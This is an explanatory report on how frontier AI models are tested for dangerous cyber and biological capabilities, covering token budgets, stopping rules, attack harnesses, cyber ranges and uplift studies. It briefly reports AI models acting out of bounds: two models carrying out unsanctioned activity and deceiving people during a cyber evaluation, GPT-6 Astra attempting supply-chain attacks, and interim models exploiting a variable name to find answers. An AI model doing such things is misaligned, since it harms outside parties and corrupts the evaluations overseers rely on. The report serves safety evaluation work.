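The formula for pass@k applies to one task at a time, and using an average success rate across different tasks can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a model solves a tenth of the tasks half of the time and can't solve the others at all. Its average success rate is 5%, which the formula converts to a pass@10 of 40%. The real figure is about 10%, because more attempts don't help with the other nine-tenths of the tasks.

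Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker may learn from a failure and give the next run better instructions, which raises the chance of success. In a real network, a failed attack may instead alert the defenders or lock an account. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would set off security alerts. Each of the ten attempts there is a fresh chance, which might not be true of ten attempts against a well-defended company.

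*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) recommends estimating from data how attempts depend on one another instead of assuming independence by default. A tester can do part of this with little effort by running each task many times and calculating pass@k for each task before averaging across tasks. To learn whether an attacker would benefit from earlier failures, the tester has to run a separate experiment in which agents receive notes from previous attempts.

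### Recognising a success

A test can give a model credit for one correct answer in a hundred even if a user couldn't tell which answer was correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that a small Llama model solved 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems at least once in 100 samples and 98.4% in 10,000. But two common ways of choosing an answer without an answer key, taking a majority vote and scoring the candidates with a second model, stopped improving at around 100 samples.

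Emadi calculates the chance that the user ends up with a correct answer by multiplying the chance that the set contains one by the chance of picking it if it does. In one of his examples, each candidate has a 20% chance of being right. A cheap method of choosing leaves enough money for ten candidates but picks correctly only 65% of the time, so the user gets a correct answer 58% of the time. A better method leaves enough for only six candidates but picks correctly 95% of the time, which raises that figure to 70%.

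Imperfect checking also limits an attacker who generates answers one by one and stops at the first that seems right. Let s be the chance that the check accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

With p = 5%, s = 90% and f = 5%, only 49% of accepted answers are correct. If the attacker allows more attempts, the check is more likely to accept an answer, but about half of the accepted answers will still be wrong.

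In much of cyber security, an attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, because it produces a stolen file or a working login. Pass@k is therefore a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve. To a novice, however, a faulty laboratory protocol may look just as convincing as a good one, and testing it in a laboratory takes far longer than generating another. For such tasks, pass@k scored with an answer key is better read as an upper limit on what a novice could achieve through repeated sampling alone. An expert who can spot the good protocol may get much closer to that limit.

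The same issue affects repeated submissions within a run. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even in the runs without feedback. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then moved away from it. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept a correct answer once they found it. Reporting results both ways, counting any submission and counting only one, would show how much of a score depends on someone recognising the right answer.

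### When to stop

AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success at several token budgets and using the budget where it is lowest as a guide. With a very small budget, almost every run fails, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern in their data on difficult tasks.

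The lowest point shows the budget at which each success costs the least, but a model may be able to do much more with a larger budget. Suppose runs with a 10-million-token limit cost $2 and succeed 10% of the time, while runs with a 50-million-token limit cost $10 and succeed 30% of the time. The cost per success rises from $20 to $33, but the success rate triples. An attacker who expects to make thousands of dollars from a break-in would pay the difference. The lowest point is therefore better treated as a minimum budget for a dangerous capability test. It also can't be calculated for a task that the model has never solved.

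A visible plateau is a better sign that the budget is large enough. McFadyen and colleagues look at how much the last doubling of the budget B added to the success rate y, and convert it to a rate of growth per tenfold increase in tokens:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

They treat a curve as nearly flat if g is below one percentage point, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the cyber puzzles at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. But the measure is sensitive to chance. With 71 puzzles and five runs of each, a curve counts as nearly flat if the last doubling adds one success, but not if it adds two. A tester who wants to rely on a plateau needs more runs, or at least an estimate of the uncertainty.

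A curve can also flatten because a limit on turns, a timeout or poor memory management stops progress while the model still has tokens left. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended because the agent kept repeating similar answers. More tokens would not have helped those runs, but a different scaffold or a fresh start might have. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview both levelled off within 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack.

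Testers usually draw the whole curve from long runs by checking how many had succeeded by each token count. METR points out that an agent might work differently if it knew it had a day instead of a week. Ideally, testers should tell the agent its budget and run some separate tests at smaller budgets, particularly if they want to know what a poorly funded attacker could do.

Newer models may need more tokens before their scores level off. Ruiloba Portilla grouped benchmark results by the half-year in which the models came out and found that performance levelled off in every period, which suggests that adding tokens does not improve performance indefinitely. But the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, so a provider that reuses last year's budget may stop a test too early.

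AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which testers can tell a model that lacks an ability from one that ran out of tokens. It plans to set them by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve new tasks. This is a stricter test than checking the average score, which can keep rising just because the model solves the same tasks more reliably. For a provider worried about a dangerous threshold, a first success on a harder task usually matters more than that gain in reliability.

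The number of attempts needs its own stopping rule. AISI's free tool optstop repeats a test until the estimated success rate is precise enough or stops getting more precise. In nine trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% and barely changed the scores, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*. The tool requires more evidence when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, notes that none of the trials triggered this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. He validated it separately. The trials also used fairly short tasks with ten repetitions each, so the savings would be smaller in a test limited to five long runs per task.

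How testers should divide a fixed number of attempts among tasks depends on what they want to know. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) shows that a model solves the most tasks when those of medium difficulty get the most attempts and the very hardest get none. A dangerous capability test may need the opposite, because whether the model can ever complete the hardest task may matter more than how many tasks it solves.

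Larkfield could start its cyber tests of L4 at 10 million tokens per run and keep doubling the budget until L4 stops solving new tasks. It could then use its remaining runs on the tasks that L4 has solved at most once. If the money runs out while L4 is still solving new tasks, Larkfield should report the score as a lower bound, publish the curve of score against token budget, and estimate the score at larger budgets. AISI is developing ways to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown also calls for curves of performance against compute, and for companies to update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use with very large budgets.

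## Which tools do models get in cyber tests?

A model in a cyber test usually gets a command line on a practice computer, often with the free security software that human professionals use. That can be enough for the strongest models. In a test published in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos took control of a defended company network without any specialised attack software. Weaker models depend more on their tools, and one that ranked 15th of 18 in that test matched Mythos after the testers gave it a purpose-built attack harness.

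### What each tool adds

The common tools remove different obstacles:

- A command line lets the model run programs and read their output. Without one, it can only describe an attack, and a grader has to guess whether the description would work.
- Code execution lets the model write its own programs, so it isn't limited to the software that the testers thought to install.
- Standard security software, such as the programs that come with the operating system Kali Linux, can map a network or check it for known weaknesses. The model still has to choose the right program and make sense of the output.
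- Program analysis tools help the model understand software that comes without source code. They translate machine code into a more readable form or let the model watch a program as it runs.
- Internet search lets the model look up documentation and read about flaws that became public after its training.

Internet access also has drawbacks, because the model may find a published solution and can reach computers outside the test. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that two models had carried out unsanctioned activity and tried to deceive people in real organisations during a cyber evaluation, according to RANE (2026).

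A specialised attack toolkit or harness handles more of the attack for the model. It can combine many commands into one, store what the agent has already found, or supply a ready-made exploit for a known flaw. The model then needs less technical skill, and its score depends more on the skill of the people who wrote the toolkit.

### How much the tools matter in each kind of test

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag puzzles like the locked archive described earlier. Most test one skill at a time, and models often need only a command line and some standard programs. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

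RAND, a US research organisation, asked people to solve a set of security challenges with AI help. Most struggled, and the AI made no statistically significant difference. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every capture-the-flag challenge in under an hour with little guidance. Both the models and the setup had changed since the first study, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

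Other tests measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit, a working means of attack. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, but it has to study how the program fails and make many attempts. It therefore needs tools for running code and analyzing programs more than tools for exploring a network.

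GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. If training explains the gap, a test without internet search could underestimate an attacker who can read about newly published flaws.

The most demanding tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The agent has to navigate many connected machines, combine dozens of steps and recover when a step fails. Specialised tools can help most in these tests because they can handle both the technical details and the record-keeping.

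### Results with and without specialised tools

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University measured how much a specialised toolkit helped six models attack ten simulated networks. Their toolkit, Incalmo, translates a model's general decisions about what to do next into exact commands. Without it, no model completed an attack, and only one model managed to copy a single file. With it, Anthropic reports, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised another four.

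The researchers designed some of Incalmo's tools for these scenarios, so it would probably help less on an unfamiliar network. The attacks also relied on known flaws, and the networks had no active defences. But the models' failures without Incalmo didn't show how much harm they could do with better tools.

Anthropic later tested whether a newer model still needed the Incalmo toolkit. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a command line and Kali's standard software on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company. Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack in 2 of 5 trials. The older Sonnet 3.5 had succeeded with Incalmo, but with the same tools as Sonnet 4.5 it had given up before looking for its targets.

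However, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks in the experiment. A tester who used only the Equifax simulation might have concluded that the model no longer needed specialised tools. The flaw in that simulation is also well documented, so the model could rely on what it had learned in training.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consulting firm Booz Allen, tested 18 American and Chinese models. Each model could issue commands on an attack machine but had no menu of tools and no supporting software. The firm's index averages two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled software and one for progress through a defended company network. Booz Allen scored that progress from the network's logs to avoid relying on the models' own accounts.

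Claude Mythos came first with 80 points and was the only model to take control of the network without a stolen employee login. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model in 15th place matched Claude Mythos after Booz Allen added an attack harness. The firm concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk.

This result concerns only one model. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject, and used its report to urge the United States to speed up work on AI agents for cyber attack and defence. It has since revised the ranking to include newer models. Even so, the result matches the Incalmo study's finding that good tools can make up for much of the difference between a weak model and a strong one. A provider therefore can't safely assume that a model poses little cyber risk just because it ranks low in a test without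 tools.

### Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 on the same network

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, allows comparison of models from different developers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps with the same token budget.

Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, which includes an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this doesn't show the model lacks skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers. The Decoder reports that a later version completed both ranges.

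In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the results a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while Mythos Preview had three successes. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 was weaker.

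The gap was wider in exploit development. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models produced one for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

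Refusals don't explain Kimi K3's lower scores. The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for the comparison, and Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. But the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they called the assessment preliminary.

CAISI's report mentions neither an attack harness nor fine-tuning for cyber attacks. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3's weights can try both, and the Booz Allen result suggests that a harness might help a lot. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing Kimi K3 with other models in a similar setup than for estimating what a skilled attacker could do with it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said in October it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A test of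 that model would need to check whether fine-tuning can restore those capabilities.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for models to find. AISI wanted to know whether a model could find its own way through a network that follows many standard defensive practices. It built the range over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

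On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this network. If the true success rate were below 78%, a streak that long would occur less than 5% of the time.

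| | Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested network | The Last Ones | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
| Planted route | Yes | Yes | No |
| Active defenders | No | No | No |
| Budget or cost per attempt | Up to 100 million tokens | Up to 100 million tokens | Median success: 15.4 hours and $168 |
| Completed attacks | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra took longer than its successor, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five hours in the title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI tested that model from 10 to 13 November, just before its release. The twelve runs would have taken longer than those four days if done one after another, so AISI must have run several in parallel.

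The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up documentation or newly published flaws. They formed and tested hypotheses about the network, and they built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. A model that can make a missing tool depends less on what the testers provide. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test in detail but doesn't list the software that AISI installed or give a token limit, so it's hard to say how plain the setup was.

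Other features of the test made the attack easier:

- AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network.

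The foothold matters most for interpreting the result, because the test gives better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer possible ways in.

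The NCSC warns that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't follow its basic security standards. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC also expects that defenders could detect such attacks, although detection helps only if they respond in time.

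GPT-5.6 Sol's result needs the most caution. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A specialised harness might also have helped. The test shows a clear difference between the models in this setup, but it doesn't establish that Sol can't complete the attack.

### What OpenAI's system cards and outside tests add

OpenAI classified GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cyber security, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI considers its Zero Energy result evidence of the second ability.

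OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the cyber evaluations that informed the Critical rating from additional tests reported for information. The card also describes a version with fewer cyber refusals for approved security professionals, according to Thesis9. OpenAI monitors its use. Some customers will have this version, so tests with safeguards off are relevant to them as well as to attackers who get around the safeguards.

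Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems without human help. It also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder exploit benchmark than ExploitBench. These results are more informative than its perfect score on ExploitBench, which can no longer show whether better tools would help the model or whether its successor is stronger.

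The 2025 system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also mentioned tools in their cyber tests, but "tools" could mean anything from a command line to a harness that carries out much of the attack. To judge a low score, a reader needs to know which tools the model had and whether it could install or write others.

Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, has tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved all 22 medium and hard single-skill challenges at least once. Sol also solved 7 of 11 longer scenarios, but only 19 of 197 challenges in a harder collection called FrontierCyber. A provider that used only the short, single-skill challenges would have seen Sol solve every one, but learned little about how it would do on a long attack like Zero Energy.

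GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol at most of the short challenges. Its average success rate was 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with Sol's 85%, but only 52% in avoiding detection, compared with Sol's 51%. Zero Energy had no active defenders, so it didn't test avoiding detection, the skill in which GPT-6 Astra had improved least.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the model's 11 successes on AISI's Zero Energy, but the two organisations used different targets, and AISI's configuration error made the first stage of the attack easier. Until AISI repeats the test from outside the network, Irregular's result is a good reason not to generalise from Zero Energy to every hardened system.

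### When ordinary tools are enough

If a model passes a suitably hard test with a command line and standard software, the provider doesn't need a specialised harness to show that the model has crossed a capability threshold. The provider can start work on safeguards without spending weeks on a stronger setup.

Specialised tools can still change how much harm an attacker could do with the same money, even if they don't change the success rate. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but at their median costs, $10,000 would pay for about 60 successful attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra and 23 with GPT-6 Astra. That difference came from the model, but a toolkit that saved a similar share of the cost would also matter to an attacker with many targets.

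A specialised harness could reverse the conclusion about a model that fails with ordinary tools. Sonnet 3.5 and Booz Allen's 15th-placed model both looked far less capable without one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes real attackers already using purpose-built agent frameworks, so a provider can't dismiss such a setup as unrealistic.

It is hard to decide how much of a toolkit's success to attribute to the model. With Incalmo, a toolkit that could carry out an entire stage of an attack after a single command, all six models at least partly succeeded on the Equifax simulation. Such a result is little evidence of how a model would perform on other networks if the toolkit contains solutions to the tester's own network. But if the toolkit contains only general tools that an attacker could plausibly have, the provider should measure its help as part of the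 risk.

Larkfield could first give L4 a command line, code execution, standard security software and program analysis tools. If L4 completes a hard range, Larkfield can treat the threshold as crossed and use further tests to estimate cost and speed. If L4 fails, Larkfield should add the open-source hacking harness it knows about and try again on several networks.

Larkfield should also run the harness with its previous model. If both models succeed, the harness may account for most of the success, and L4 may add little to what attackers can already do. But Larkfield would also learn that it had underestimated the previous model.

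## Which tools do models get in biological and chemical tests?

In recent biological tests, a model usually gets a command line and Python, often web search, and sometimes specialised AI models for predicting or designing proteins. Chemical tests are much rarer, and the system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026 name no chemistry software for these tests. Few testers have run the same task with and without tools, even in biology. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from October, notes that existing evaluations don't capture how much biological tools increase a model's dangerous capabilities.

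### From literature search to laboratory robots

Literature search lets a model look up papers, databases and manuals, so the model depends less on what it learned in training. Code and standard analysis software let it work with data that would be impractical to read as text, such as thousands of genetic sequences.

Specialised design models are AI systems trained mainly on scientific data. Some predict a protein's three-dimensional structure and others propose new sequences. Protein language models, such as the freely available ESM-2, learn patterns from known proteins and can estimate whether a new sequence is likely to work. RAND points out that such tools generally require specialised expertise, which is a barrier to misuse by non-experts. An agent could lower this barrier by choosing the right tool, preparing its inputs and explaining its output. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*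 (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that an agent can do this without advancing biology.

A model linked to laboratory equipment can write programs for machines, such as robots that move small amounts of liquid between containers. In early work by chemists in 2023, ChemCrow connected GPT-4 to a collection of chemistry programs, and Coscientist used GPT-4 to plan experiments and run them on automated equipment. Both were research demonstrations, and GPT-4 is far weaker than today's models.

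### Three kinds of test

Testers have gradually moved from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it expands what people could do. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes this shift at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Tools affect the two kinds of test differently.

| Kind of test | What it measures | What tools change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model's answers are correct | Search can supply a missing fact, or the published answer |
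| Agent tasks on a computer | Whether the model can produce a working program, design or prediction | Some tasks are impossible without the tools |
| Human uplift studies | How much better people do with the model than without it | Tools can help both groups, so the result depends on who gets them |

Models already do very well on knowledge questions. Virologists average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about solving problems in the laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 55.8%. GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April, higher than every expert who took the test.

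OpenAI's descriptions of its question sets don't specify whether the model could search the web. Search would probably make little difference on some sets. One uses 52 laboratory procedures that experts wrote for the test and that aren't available online, so the model can't simply look up the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on it, compared with 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile. The model stayed below OpenAI's threshold on only one set, scoring 41.4% against a threshold of 54%. That set uses published procedures from a dataset by the research organisation FutureHouse. Search might raise the score, because the model could compare the faulty procedure in the question with the original.

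Refusals affected scores more than a search engine would be expected to. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on a test of practical know-how, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI also calculates an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions, so the two organisations' adjusted scores aren't comparable.

### Agents that use biological software

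*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three computer-based tasks, including writing code for a liquid-handling robot. In SecureBio's runs of the benchmark, agents work in a plain ReAct loop with Python, a command line, a sequence-similarity search program and a robot simulator. Every agent that Liu and colleagues tested outscored the median expert on all three tasks. The agents did best when they could draw on published knowledge and well-documented procedures, and less well on a task that required new reasoning about biological data.

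ABC-Bench relies mostly on ordinary software. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) also includes specialised design models, such as AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Earlier risk assessments mostly tested a language model or a design model alone. Such tests can miss a risk that arises only when an agent can operate software that its user couldn't. ABLE's nine tasks together make up a protein-design project, from planning to checking the result.

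RAND's evidence on this point is more limited. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can manage their first interactions with biological tools. It recommended separate tests of whether agents can design anything useful with them, which is much harder than starting a program correctly.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 show how refusals can make agent scores hard to interpret. In one ABLE task, the model stated a refusal in every run but often kept working on a supposedly safer alternative that earned points on the original task. Testers lose evidence of the model's ability if they exclude these runs and understate that ability if they score them as zero. GPT-5.5 also made simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting a Python script with the wrong indentation, that a competent user would have fixed in seconds.

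OpenAI uses a set of prediction tasks to judge whether a model is approaching OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology, which concerns new and highly dangerous threats. The tasks use harmless or indirect stand-ins, and the correct answers come from laboratory experiments. The table gives the best score from GPT-6 Astra or, where OpenAI tested it, the helpful-only version.

| What the model predicts | Software and data that OpenAI lists | Best score | Threshold |
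|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus will assemble | Python, web search, 5,000 measured examples, output from a protein language model | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | Measurements for about half of the changes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well viruses enter cells | Not specified | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve | Python, standard sequence software, three families of biological AI models | 12.58 | 9.40 (lower is better) |

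GPT-6 Astra didn't reach any of the thresholds. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and set them with expert advice, including a survey of 14 outside experts for the last three thresholds. Only the last task gave the model a broad choice of specialised tools, and OpenAI doesn't report a result for that task without them, so we can't tell whether the tools helped but the model was still too weak, or whether it failed to use them well.

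GPT-6 Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the virus-shell task (0.528 compared with 0.529), although it was much more capable in cyber security. SecureBio, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, did find progress on six tasks in which an agent has to rebuild a biological AI model from its published paper. The helpful-only version reached 83% of the original models' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate proteins judged designable within the limits on time and computing power. If an agent can rebuild a specialised tool by itself, a provider that withholds the tool from a test may not learn much about what the agent could do with more time.

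A test's computer environment can also give away answers. OpenAI retired a protein-binding task in which the model had to find the one candidate out of five that worked, without being told that there was only one. Some interim versions of the model worked out that there was only one from a variable name in the test environment. The released model scored 0%. Picking one candidate at random would presumably have been right about 20% of the time, so the score probably reflects the unusual format as well as a lack of biological skill.

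### One task with and without a biological model

Anthropic ran the clearest comparison in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The task resembles the first one in OpenAI's table. The model received 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus shell and had to estimate how likely each was to assemble correctly. It had one powerful graphics processor, 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and no internet access. Anthropic varied the other resources:

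- In the first condition, the model had neither a protein language model nor biological training data.
- In the second, it also had ESM-2 and could combine that model's predictions with its own reasoning.
- In the third, it had public data from which to train its own protein language model. Anthropic repeated this condition with general protein data, with data on related virus shells, and with both.

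Anthropic ran eight attempts in each condition. With reasoning alone, Mythos 5.1 made better predictions than a simple application of ESM-2, Anthropic's bar for notable capability. A model can therefore avoid a low score on this task without biological tools.

The tools changed which model looked best. Mythos 5.1 scored highest of the tested models when it had only its own reasoning and when it trained on general protein data. With ESM-2, it was roughly level with Claude Mythos 5. When the training data included related virus shells, it did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. Those shells came from a different variety of the virus, so part of the task was to notice where the data could be misleading. A provider that ran only one of these conditions could misjudge which of its models was most capable.

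Dyno Therapeutics developed both Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions of the task, but the two scores measure different things. Anthropic's threshold was to beat ESM-2, and Mythos 5.1 did. GPT-6 Astra also beat ESM-2 in OpenAI's version, by 0.528 to 0.288, but fell short of OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. GPT-6 Astra had thousands of measured examples to learn from, whereas Mythos 5.1 had none for the sequences in its test. Mythos 5.1's pass and GPT-6 Astra's failure are therefore no evidence that Mythos 5.1 is better at biology.

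A second Anthropic experiment comes closer to design. Models analysed measurements of sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, without being told what the measurements meant, then proposed sequences that should score higher. They had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, scientific Python software and one million tokens. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos 5.1 beat three-quarters of them at design and 90% at prediction.

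Anthropic also ran a version in which models could read eight scored reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but this version also allowed 24 hours and twice as many tokens, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reports alone. The improvement suggests that results from the shorter setup understate what the model can do in a longer design project.

### Studies of people working with a model

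A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found a controlled trial of this kind at only one of seven developers. That trial, by Anthropic, gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The trial measured planning and involved no laboratory work.

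Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without the model.

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. The ratio depends on which tools each group has. In an invented example, 10% of novices can finish a harmless design task with a search engine, and 12% can if they also have free design software. With a model but no design software, 20% succeed, and with a model that can run the software, 45% do. A study that leaves out the software would measure an uplift of 20/10 = 2, while a study that gives it to both groups would measure 45/12 = 3.75. Few novices can use the software without help, so a study that leaves it out could miss much of the model's effect.

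The second comparison is more relevant to risk, since an attacker without the model could still download free software. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) likewise compare access to a model against access to public tools alone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition in which the model works by itself, and varying the scaffold, tools and computing power where possible.

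The results so far depend on whether people worked at a computer or in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight sets of tasks and found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Only two of the eight sets were agent tasks. The 47 people who did the long coding and agent tasks had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, and each typically completed one task. The study therefore gives better evidence about answering questions than about using biological software.

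*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory study in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five practical tasks over eight weeks. They were randomly assigned to use language models or only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that block biological requests. There was no meaningful difference in how many people completed the core sequence of tasks, at about 5% with models and 7% without. So few people succeeded that even a doubling of the completion rate would probably have gone undetected.

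The study also tested models from mid-2025 and didn't vary their tools, so a current agent with design software and automated equipment might help novices more. But the result is good evidence that a model can score highly on laboratory questions without making a beginner capable of laboratory work.

### Why a science product makes these tools hard to leave out

Under the Code's second minimum, a provider must test its model with scaffolds and tools that match those people are likely to use with it. In biology, providers often know what these tools are because they sell them or seek customers who use them. Anthropic, for example, invites biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2, which has weaker biological safeguards than the version for the general public (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A provider with such a programme can hardly claim that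 it doesn't expect laboratory scientists to use its model.

Ordinary coding products can also help with biology. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* that Claude Code and Codex have made computational biology more accessible, because an agent can turn a researcher's general instructions into working analysis and design software. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites research in which agents built their own chains of biological models and used them to design working nanobodies, small proteins that bind to a target.

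Suppose Larkfield sells a research assistant that connects L4 to software for predicting protein structures. The second minimum plainly covers that setup, and a test made up only of knowledge questions would not match it. Even if Larkfield sold no science product, its customers could run L4 in a coding agent and have it install free design software, so a lack of interest in the science market would not justify excluding this use.

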